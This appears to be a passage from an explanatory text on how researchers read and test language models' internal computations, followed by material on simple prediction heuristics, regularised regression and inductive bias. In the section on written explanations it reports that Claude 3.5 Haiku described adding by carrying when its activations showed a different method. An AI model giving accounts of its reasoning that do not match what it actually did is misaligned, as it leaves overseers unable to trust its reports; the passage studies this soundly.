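Models can also fail when they don't have to remember anything. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years, adds three statements about who was born in the same year as whom, and then asks for a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of training text, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt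 also included 500 tokens of background text.

A wrong answer does not show which step failed. The model may have identified the right friend and then failed to retrieve the birthday. Even when the answer is right, it can be unclear how the model reached it, unless the facts are invented. So researchers also look at the model's activations.

### Reading the activations

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input and predicts some property from them. To look for Texas, a researcher would run the model on prompts about cities in many states and record the activations at one layer. She would then train the probe to name the state and test it on cities that it had not seen. The simplest probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property such as "the state is Texas", a linear probe calculates

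p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. If the probe does much better than chance on new cities, the state is decodable from that layer.

Researchers can also read activations without training a classifier. A language model's last step turns its final activations into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies this step to the activations of a middle layer, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the lens to a model trained on two-step questions. At the word for the first relation (in the Dallas example, the part about the containing state), the bridge entity had a high probability by the fifth layer, and the second step began after that. One would expect this order from a model that finds the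 bridge entity first, although the paper presents the role of this layer as a conjecture to test further.

The logit lens often gives unreadable results in early layers because it relies on the assumption that all layers encode information in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer at the current and later positions in the text, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. It then lists the tokens that the activations make the model more likely to produce at some point. These can include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In its basic form, the lens identifies only single tokens, so it can miss a name that the model splits into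 several.

### Decodable but not used

A probe can detect Texas in a model's activations even if the model never uses that information. Dallas is in Texas, so activations that identify the city also carry information about the state. With enough training examples, the probe can learn which cities belong to which state and infer the state itself. Testing the probe on new cities makes this explanation less likely, but the model may still represent the state without using it to choose an answer.

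In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) use a skin-cancer classifier to demonstrate the problem. They added a fake microscope-lens mark to some of the test images but to none of the training images, so the model could not have learned to rely on the mark. As they made the mark coincide more often with melanoma, the linear probe's score for the mark rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all the properties they examined. This is probably because the model's last layers represent melanoma, and a probe can predict the mark from melanoma. The score therefore depended on the choice of test images as well as on the model.

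Rane and colleagues' remedy is to start from the properties and measure how much of the variation in the activations they explain. Neuroscientists already study brains this way, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a general case for using the approach alongside ordinary probes. Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, analyzes all the properties and the outcome together, giving each a share of the variation at every layer and reporting how much remains unexplained. When two properties vary together, ICON assigns the variation they could both explain to the one that contributes more. In the skin-cancer test, it attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the mark.

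ICON was also tested in simulations where the correct shares were known. In the layer before the output, its error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, measured by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. One layer earlier, ICON's error was 0.34, meaning it put about a third of the total in the wrong place.

One model uses brain scans to classify people as binge drinkers or not, and is right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scan does not include a record of the person's sex, but ICON attributed more of the model's output to sex than to any other property. The model apparently inferred sex from the scan as an intermediate quantity and used it as a proxy for drinking. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This fits ICON's result, though the retrained model is a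 different model and was trained on fewer people.

The second model predicts age from a brain scan. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, presumably because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON attributed almost nothing to employment status, and a statistical test found no sign that the prediction depended on it once age and the other properties were known. ICON seems clearly better than a probe for finding candidates, but it can miss properties that the model encodes nonlinearly. Its rule for shared variation would also understate the weaker of two correlated properties, even if the model used both. Rane and colleagues advise confirming its results with targeted tests.

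*Mirage Probes* applies probing to vision-language models that may be answering without using the image, a behaviour that Asadi and colleagues measured without examining the models' internals. The researchers reworded each question four times and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded without the image that it could not answer. Where possible, they paired one answer of each kind to the same question about the same image, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

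Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the activations passed from layer to layer, identified the label in 57% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the responses got 45% to 67% and was always less accurate than the probe on the same benchmark, once by little more than a percentage point. On the larger sets of unpaired examples, the word classifier was more accurate than this kind of linear probe in every comparison, so the probes' advantage depended on the pairing.

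Other probes, given the change in activations between the two runs, reached 71% to 97% on the paired data. But the labels also came from comparing the two runs, which may explain part of the probes' success. The labels are also uncertain, because an unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. As *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes, the study did not test the models with a wrong image.

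*Mirage Probes* suggests that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and another in which it builds a false image internally and answers from that. The evidence for the second kind comes from a radiology benchmark, where nearly all the mirage-like answers were to questions that another model judged impossible to answer without the image. But a model can respond to such a question without representing any image, by giving a likely answer such as Yes. The paper calls its evidence correlational and the division into two kinds a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to change the activations and see how the answers change.

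### Changing the activations

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the Dallas question with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first built a replacement for part of the model that was easier to interpret. The replacement has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then graphed how active features raised or lowered one another on the way to the answer. In the graph, "Dallas" features raised "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

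The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features hardly changed the "Texas" features, but the model no longer named a capital. In the most informative test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

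A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't produce "Sacramento", so the second step must have used whatever state the activations represented. Texas was therefore decodable from the activations and also affected the answer. However, the swap does not show that all of the model's confidence in "Austin" came through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also used a shortcut that linked Dallas directly to Austin, alongside the two steps.

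The same method works when the intermediate quantity is a diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked it for one further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. They found features inside the model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When they suppressed the features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

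It is unclear how far these results generalise. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The interventions can also push activations to values they would not normally take. *Verbalizable Representations* uses a gentler swap, which exchanges the strengths of two concepts in the activations and leaves the rest unchanged.

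That study also looks at when a newer Claude model needs such intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens picks out a small set of representations, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic adds in its summary that recalling simple facts does not involve these representations. But once one of them stands for France, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. This fits the idea that a model needs an explicit intermediate quantity to combine facts, but not to retrieve a single familiar one.

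### Adding without carrying

Arithmetic is a good test of the claim that machines compute everything, because the textbook method specifies each intermediate quantity. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a different method from the textbook one. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a sum near 92. At the same time, another group worked out only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Both inputs affected both parts of the calculation, but the model did not need to compute the carried 1, which the textbook method requires.

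The features for the last digit are also active outside plain sums, such as when the model predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if these features determine the last digit. So the model adds by combining rules of thumb, each of which gives only part of the answer.

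### Attribution scores and written explanations

Two other sources of evidence seem to avoid this work. The first is an attribution score, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. When two inputs vary together, the division can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model. For example, the function f(x1, x2) = x1 from earlier ignores its second input. If each input is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two are always equal in the data, the average output is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, so the score has to divide the 0.5 difference between them.

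| Scoring rule | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vary each input independently of the other | 0.5 | 0 |
| Infer the unknown input from the known one, and count x1 first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Infer the unknown input from the known one, and count x2 first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Infer the unknown input from the known one, and average the two orders | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1 too. The expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, and learning x1 afterward doesn't change it, even though x1 is the only input the function uses. The last row is a form of Shapley value, a popular score from game theory. It is a reasonable measure of which inputs carry information about the output, but it is wrong as evidence of what the function used, since it gives x2 half the credit. The first row is right about the function, but calculating it requires feeding in combinations,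 such as 1 and 0, that never occur in the data. A real model may behave strangely on these.

Even perfect scores for the inputs would not show which intermediate quantities a model computes. Any score based only on inputs and outputs will be the same for two programs that always give the same output for the same input, such as the two in the first section that report whether a sum is even.

The second source is the model's own explanation. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook method, but not the one they found in its activations. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method. Steps that a model writes down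 before answering, rather than after as here, could be more accurate because the answer can depend on them.

A model's written explanation can be accurate. In the pregnancy example, the model wrote that the findings suggested pre-eclampsia, and the intervention confirmed that pre-eclampsia features had affected its answer. In another example, the model recommended asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. It listed his symptoms and then wrote that chest pain could point to an acute heart problem. Features for that problem were active, but the listed symptoms contributed to them weakly at most. The swollen ankles and breathlessness did contribute to features for heart failure, which also helped produce the answer. A reader could not tell from the explanation how little the listed symptoms had contributed to the features for an acute heart problem.

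## Deciding how many inputs a prediction needs

Experiments on a model's inputs and activations can show what information it used to reach an answer, but not whether that information was necessary. One can test this by building another predictor with fewer inputs and comparing the two on new cases. The predictor with fewer inputs is often almost as accurate, and it can be more accurate when training examples are scarce.

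Sometimes a single input makes many others unnecessary. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) describes how the crew of a passenger plane decided where to land after losing both engines on departure from New York's LaGuardia Airport in 2009. Whether the plane could glide back depended on its weight, speed and altitude, and on the wind. The crew watched whether the airport stayed in the same place in the windscreen instead of calculating with these inputs. A plane will fall short of a destination that appears to rise. They concluded that LaGuardia was out of reach and landed on the Hudson River. According to the copilot, later simulations consistently showed that the plane would have crashed before reaching the airport. Weight, speed and wind all affect the plane's path, and the view through the windscreen shows where that path leads. By the definition in the first section,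 these inputs therefore become much less relevant once the crew look out.

### Inputs that add little

Researchers rarely know in advance exactly which inputs the others make redundant. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this on a large scale through a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They used data from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around the year 2000, with interviews, home visits and psychological tests. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables about each, from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, the organisers also released six outcomes from age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. 160 teams built models using any method they liked, and the organisers scored the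 predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

The score was

R² = 1 − [sum of (y − ŷ)²] / [sum of (y − ȳ)²],

where y is a family's actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is less impressive than it sounds. It means that the squared error fell by 20%, which reduces the typical error by only about 11%.

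Salganik and colleagues compared these models with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The regression was only slightly worse than the best model for each outcome, and it beat many of the other submissions.

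The contest shows that the remaining variables, nearly 13,000 of them, were almost useless to these teams, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant. The teams had outcomes for at most about 2,100 families, so they had about six variables for every family they could learn from. With more variables than families, a regression can fit the training outcomes perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which are useless for new families. Some of the variables may well be relevant even if 2,100 examples are too few to learn how to use them.

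The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the true outcomes. Errors depended much more on the family than on the method, and for evictions and lay-offs the large errors came from families where the event had happened. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for these yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because the outcomes were not equally common. In the training data, 6% of families had an eviction and 21% had a lay-off. To study why such predictions fail, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families in depth, and they suggested in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) that the causes may apply broadly.

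COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear predictor with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which they describe as having 137. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the two inputs were the defendant's age and total number of previous convictions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives COMPAS's accuracy in this study as 65%.

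*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* gives the figure of 137 as "up to 137 variables" from a questionnaire, and not every question on a form necessarily affects the score. The experiment therefore shows that two inputs are enough to match COMPAS, but not that COMPAS used another 135 to no effect or that no third input could improve on 65%. In a rejoinder, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues read the study as questioning all statistical prediction tools. The two-input result can't support that conclusion, because a rule that combines age and previous convictions is also a statistical tool.

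Extra inputs can also cause problems unrelated to learning, such as data-entry mistakes. *The Age of Secrecy* notes that typing errors and missing answers are common when people enter data by hand. A rule that needs only two numbers gives a clerk fewer chances to make these mistakes.

### Recovering many unknowns from a few measurements

When most of the unknown quantities are zero, it can also be possible to work out all of them from fewer measurements than there are quantities. Mathematicians call a list of mostly zeros sparse, and they call this method sparse recovery. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, developed the theory in papers published in 2006.

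Suppose a laboratory has four water samples and knows that exactly one contains a pollutant. It could test all four. Instead it mixes one drop from each and measures the total amount of pollutant, then mixes one drop from the first sample, two from the second, three from the third and four from the fourth, and measures again. If x1 to x4 are the amounts per drop, the two readings are

x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 and x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 + 4x4.

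Only one sample is polluted, so the first reading gives its amount of pollution per drop, and the second reading divided by the first gives its position. If the readings are 5 and 15, the third sample is polluted, with 5 units per drop.

If the assumption is false, the same arithmetic gives a wrong answer. Suppose the second and fourth samples each contain 2.5 units per drop. The first reading is still 5, and the second is still 15 (2 × 2.5 + 4 × 2.5). The laboratory would conclude that the third sample is polluted, although it is clean. A further mixture, with 1, 4, 9 and 16 drops, would reveal the mistake, because it would read 50 instead of the 45 expected if only the third sample were polluted.

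The number of measurements needed depends on k, the number of non-zero entries. Two different lists with at most k non-zero entries each can differ in at most 2k places. The measurements therefore identify the list if changing 2k or fewer entries always changes at least one reading. A set of 2k well-chosen measurements can guarantee this, and a smaller set can't, unless the whole list has fewer than 2k entries. Two measurements are enough if one sample is polluted, but if two out of four are polluted, the laboratory would need four measurements and might as well test each sample separately.

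The minimum of 2k assumes exact readings and a search through every possible combination of positions, which is impractical for long lists. Candès, Romberg and Tao studied a faster method, as did Donoho. It chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum among all those that fit the readings, but it needs more measurements. In the water example, both explanations of the readings have a sum of 5, so this method couldn't choose between them even if the laboratory knew that only one sample was polluted. With suitably random measurements, the method finds the right list with high probability once the number of measurements reaches some multiple of k × log(n), where n is the length of the list. If k stays the same, going from a thousand unknowns to a million only doubles this number.

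Both mixtures contain water from all four samples, so the laboratory leaves none out. Because it knows that only one sample is polluted, it needs only two measurements instead of four. A regression method called the lasso uses a similar sum of absolute values, but it leaves out many inputs by setting their weights to zero. It works best when few inputs matter.

### Take-the-best and tallying

In both of these cases, a predictor can omit some inputs because other inputs, or an assumption about the world, supply the missing information. Researchers who study simple heuristics make the more surprising claim that ignoring relevant inputs can improve predictions. These heuristics are decision rules that deliberately leave out some inputs or give every input equal weight. Researchers usually test them by having them judge which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities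 has the higher rate of homelessness. A later section covers whether people use these rules well.

The rules take their inputs as cues, which here are yes-or-no facts. The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of pairs in the training data that the cue alone gets right and W the number it gets wrong. Pairs for which both cities have the same value don't count. Take-the-best then works as follows.

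1. Look up the cue with the highest validity for both cities.
2. If the cities have the same value, move on to the next-best cue. If no cues are left, guess.
3. If they differ, choose the city that the cue favours and ignore all the remaining cues.

Tallying means looking up every cue, counting how many favour each city and choosing the city with more, or guessing if the counts are equal. Every cue has the same weight, however good it is. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives data for four US cities on six cues, listed in order of validity. A 1 means that the city has the cue value associated with more homelessness.

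| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High temperature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

For Los Angeles and Chicago, take-the-best stops at the first cue, because only Los Angeles has rent control, and correctly chooses Los Angeles as the city with more homeless people. Tallying makes the same choice by 6 to 4. For Chicago and New York, both rules wrongly choose New York, take-the-best because of rent control and tallying by 5 to 4. For Los Angeles and New York, take-the-best has to check all six cues. Both rules get five of the six possible pairs right, but take-the-best looks up two cues on average, while tallying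 always looks up six.

The two rules agree on every pair here, but they can disagree on others. If a fifth city had rent control and a 0 on everything else, take-the-best would rank it above Chicago because of that one cue, while tallying would choose Chicago by 4 to 1.

Take-the-best ignores inputs only when it makes a decision. Somebody must first have measured all six cues in the training cities to rank them. Şimşek and Buckmann quote critics who calculated that ranking the cues for a similar task with German cities would take 30,627 comparisons, one for each of 9 cues in each of the 3,403 possible pairs of 83 cities. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a small sample of the pairs gives good results, as it did in their experiments, but somebody must still measure every cue for the cities in that sample.

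### Why ignoring a relevant input can help

The usual comparison in these tests is with linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, using the weights that minimize squared error on the training data. With few training cases, some of those weights will fit chance patterns in the sample. This is called overfitting, and it makes predictions on new cases worse. In *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, Collins gives the example of a model that predicts how many pupils drop out of a school. Adding the school's colours as an input might improve the model's fit to the training data by chance, but would then make its predictions for other schools worse.

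School colours are irrelevant, so it is obvious that a model should ignore them. To see why ignoring a relevant input can help, imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples of the same size. Its average squared error on new cases is

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction over all these samples and the best possible prediction. Variance measures how much the predictions differ between samples, and noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction.

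Suppose an input x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of the other inputs. Its true weight w is 0.2, and the noise has a variance σ² of 1. Leaving x out biases the model, which adds w² = 0.04 to its squared error. A model that includes x has to estimate w from n training cases. The estimate is right on average, but its variance adds about σ²/n to the squared error. This is 0.1 with 10 cases, so leaving x out is better, and 0.01 with 100 cases, so including it is better. The two errors are equal at about σ²/w² = 25 cases. Although x is always relevant, with fewer cases than that the model can't estimate its weight well enough for including it to help.

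A regression has to estimate such a weight for every input, and the task is harder when inputs vary together, because it must separate their effects. Tallying learns only the direction of each cue, that is, whether having more of it favours one answer or the other. Şimşek and Buckmann calculate how quickly this is possible. Suppose a cue is right in 80% of the comparisons in which the two options differ, and a learner sees one such comparison. It will infer the correct direction with a probability of 0.8. In a new comparison, the cue then gives the right answer with a probability of

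0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The probability of a correct prediction is 74% after three comparisons and 77% after five. More examples can't raise it above 80%, which is the accuracy of a learner that knows the direction for certain, so a handful of examples is enough to get most of the possible accuracy.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) shows both effects in one data set. The task is to decide which of two houses sold for more, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and the current taxes. Take-the-best predicted new pairs better than regression when the training data contained 20 pairs of houses, but regression was better with 100 pairs.

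### The contests

The best-known evidence comes from Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, who in 1999 compared the heuristics with regression on 20 real data sets. The tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each data set contained 11 to 395 objects, such as cities or houses, and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers trained each method on half of the objects and tested it on the other half.

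| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the training data best but predicted new data worst, which is consistent with overfitting. Its accuracy fell by nine points, while each heuristic's fell by four. In the smallest data set, half of the objects was only five or six, so regression had at most 15 pairs to learn from.

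The margin is only three points, however, and regression was not the strongest method available. The researchers had reduced the cues to yes-or-no values, usually by splitting them at the median, so regression couldn't use the finer differences it is designed to use. On the same 20 problems, two other researchers tested a Bayesian network, a model that estimates which cues depend on one another, and it took days of computing time. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best came within three points of the network on average. They present this as a success for the heuristic, but the network used more of the information and did better.

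Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe when each heuristic should do well. Take-the-best always makes the same choices as a linear model in which each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, such as 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favors one option, the other two don't need checking, because their weights add up to only 3. When the best linear model has weights like these, in the same order, no linear model can be more accurate than take-the-best. This was true of 4 of the 20 data sets. Tallying benefits from many cues, because later cues can correct errors from earlier ones.

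Şimşek and Buckmann ran a larger comparison on 63 data sets, most of them from two earlier studies, with 13 to 601 objects each. They trained on half of the objects and measured average accuracy on the rest.

| Method | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Here regression is slightly ahead. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the data sets and the kind of regression were different, and many cues kept their full range of values. But it makes it hard to argue that heuristics are generally better. The rule in the fourth row, which picks one cue during training and uses only that one, came within 1.3 points of regression, so in a typical data set all the other cues together added very little.

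The heuristics did better when Şimşek and Buckmann supplied the training pairs one at a time. Tallying was generally the most accurate when there were very few pairs, although it came last when training used half of the objects.

They also tested whether take-the-best would improve if it accounted for redundancy among cues. It evaluates each cue separately when ranking them, so two cues that nearly always agree may take first and second place. A "greedy" version chooses each later cue by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. It estimates each later position from fewer pairs, although it seems the more sensible procedure. In 35 of the 63 data sets, the simple ranking was better at some training sizes and never worse. The greedy one had that advantage in only 4. In 2 others, the simple ranking was better at smaller training sizes and the greedy one at larger sizes.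 The two did equally well in the remaining 22, usually because the first cue settled nearly every comparison.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Psychologists use the term "less-is-more effect" for cases where a rule that uses less information predicts better. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, use such results to challenge the common view that heuristics save effort by sacrificing accuracy. In 2009, Gigerenzer and Brighton had made the stronger claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort to use.

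Parpart and colleagues dispute that stronger claim. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

Here y is the list of outcomes, X contains the inputs and w is the list of weights. The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second is a penalty on large weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as θ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The penalty is equivalent to a prior, a belief held before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has variance η², then θ = σ²/η², so a narrow curve, which is a strong prior, gives a large θ.

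For a single input, such as x in the earlier example, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary estimate of the weight by n/(n + θ). The table gives the squared error that each approach adds.

| Training cases | Leave x out | Ordinary regression | Ridge regression, θ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Ridge regression is best in every row. It never ignores x, but it gives the data less influence when there are few training cases. The best θ is the same for every sample size because it depends only on the noise and the true weight (σ²/w² = 25). But nobody knows the true weight in advance. With θ = 1,000 and 100 training cases, ridge regression would add 0.033 to the prediction error, over three times as much as ordinary regression.

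Leaving x out altogether corresponds to an infinite θ. Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases in a similar way. For tallying, they assume that the direction of each cue is known, so the prior is half of a bell curve, on the correct side of zero. As the prior gets stronger, the training data lose their influence and the expected size of every weight approaches

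η × √(2/π), or about 0.8η.

All the weights become tiny and equal. A comparison depends only on which option has the higher total, so the model gives the same answer as tallying, which uses weights of 1.

Take-the-best needs a different construction, because it depends on which cue is best. The second model predicts the outcome once for each cue. Each prediction has a direct weight for its own cue and cross-weights for all the others, and the penalty applies only to the cross-weights. Without a penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, the cross-weights become zero, so each prediction depends on one cue, with a weight of 2v − 1. The model then uses the prediction furthest from zero. That prediction comes from the most valid cue on which the options differ, which is the cue take-the-best would use.

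A range of models that differ only in the strength of the prior now connects ordinary regression to each heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tested these models on the same 20 data sets, with 10, 20 or 115 training pairs, and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data. In the first model, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in all 20 data sets. The second model gave the same result when they counted the predictions for each option instead of following the strongest prediction, a rule that makes tallying the model's extreme case. With the take-the-best rule, they again report this result for all 20 data sets in the main text, but in the appendix they say only that performance usually peaked at an intermediate strength.

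The less-is-more effect did appear. When the methods had to learn the direction of each cue from 10 or 20 pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it in 11. But when the methods were given the directions in advance, regression beat tallying. Much of regression's weakness on small samples therefore seems to come from giving some cues weights with the wrong sign.

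The proof that the heuristics are limits of Bayesian models is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on the data sets. It is also true that ignoring information is never optimal, as long as the model combines the information with the right prior. Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strength by trying about 20 values and comparing accuracy on the test pairs. Someone with ten training pairs and a decision to make can't do that. But accuracy peaked at roughly the same strength at all three sample sizes, so experience with similar problems could help in choosing a value.

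Parpart and colleagues' argument concerns information that one already has, and deliberately sets aside the effort of using it. But take-the-best can also reduce how much information has to be collected. A doctor who stops after the first informative test spares her patient the others, and might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions in return. Research on heuristics has established that rules which ignore relevant inputs can beat ordinary regression when training data are scarce. Parpart and colleagues have established that this happens because of a defect in ordinary regression, not because having less information helps.

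### Starting from a heuristic

If the right strength is hard to know, one solution is to choose a prior that does little damage when it is too strong. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, point out that zero is often a strange starting assumption. Nobody would expect the quality of a new house to have no connection with the experience of its builders. They replace the penalty in ridge regression with

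θ‖w − w_prior‖²,

so that a stronger penalty pulls the weights towards w_prior, which they obtain by fitting tallying or take-the-best to the training data first.

In the example above, suppose the heuristic suggests a weight of 0.15 for x when the true weight is 0.2. Even an infinite θ would then add only (0.2 − 0.15)² = 0.0025 to the squared error, far less than the 0.04 from leaving x out. Ordinary regression would need 400 training cases to get its added error down to 0.0025.

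Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this on the 20 data sets with 50 training pairs. Standard ridge regression did well overall but got worse when the penalty was large. The models that started from a heuristic stayed accurate at every penalty strength. *Robust priors for regularized regression* reports the same pattern when the models learned from 100 cases to tell malignant from benign breast tumours by nine features of the cells.

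A nonzero prior was not enough by itself. When the researchers made a prior by shuffling the ordinary regression weights among the cues, it performed poorly as its strength increased. The unshuffled weights, estimated from a separate part of the training data, made a worse prior than the heuristics did on most of the data sets, even though regression, unlike the heuristics, accounts for how the cues vary together.

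## Finding what a model assumes when examples are few

Tallying, ordinary regression and ridge regression can learn from the same ten pairs of houses and make different predictions about the eleventh, because they start from different assumptions about the weights. Every learner needs some assumption to make predictions about pairs it hasn't seen.

### Why examples leave unseen cases open

Suppose a learner has to use three yes-or-no inputs to predict whether an alarm will sound: whether there is smoke, whether somebody has pressed the mute button, and whether the room is dark. The inputs can combine in eight ways, and the learner has seen five of them.

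| Smoke | Mute pressed | Dark | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | silent |
| no | no | yes | silent |
| no | yes | no | silent |
| yes | no | no | sounds |
| yes | no | yes | sounds |

The rule "it sounds when there is smoke" fits all five cases. So does "it sounds when there is smoke and nobody has pressed mute". Eight rules fit in total, one for each way of filling in the three cases the learner has not seen.

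| Unseen case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute and dark, no smoke | silent | silent | silent | silent | sounds | sounds | sounds | sounds |
| Smoke and mute, not dark | silent | silent | sounds | sounds | silent | silent | sounds | sounds |
| Smoke, mute and dark | silent | sounds | silent | sounds | silent | sounds | silent | sounds |

Rule 1 depends on the mute button, unlike rule 4. In every row, four rules predict an alarm and four predict silence, so the five examples favour neither answer. More examples would not change this, because even after seven cases two rules still fit, and they predict different outcomes for the eighth.

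To make a prediction, the learner needs a reason from outside the examples to prefer one of these rules. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called such a reason a bias in 1980, and researchers now usually call it an inductive bias. (The previous section used "bias" for the gap between a model's average prediction and the best one.) Most people would choose rule 1 because they know from other devices what mute buttons do, and that knowledge is also an inductive bias.

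Now suppose that each of the eight rules is equally likely to be the true one. Whatever the learner predicts for the three unseen cases, one of the rules agrees with it on all three, three rules agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. The average number of correct predictions is

(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.5,

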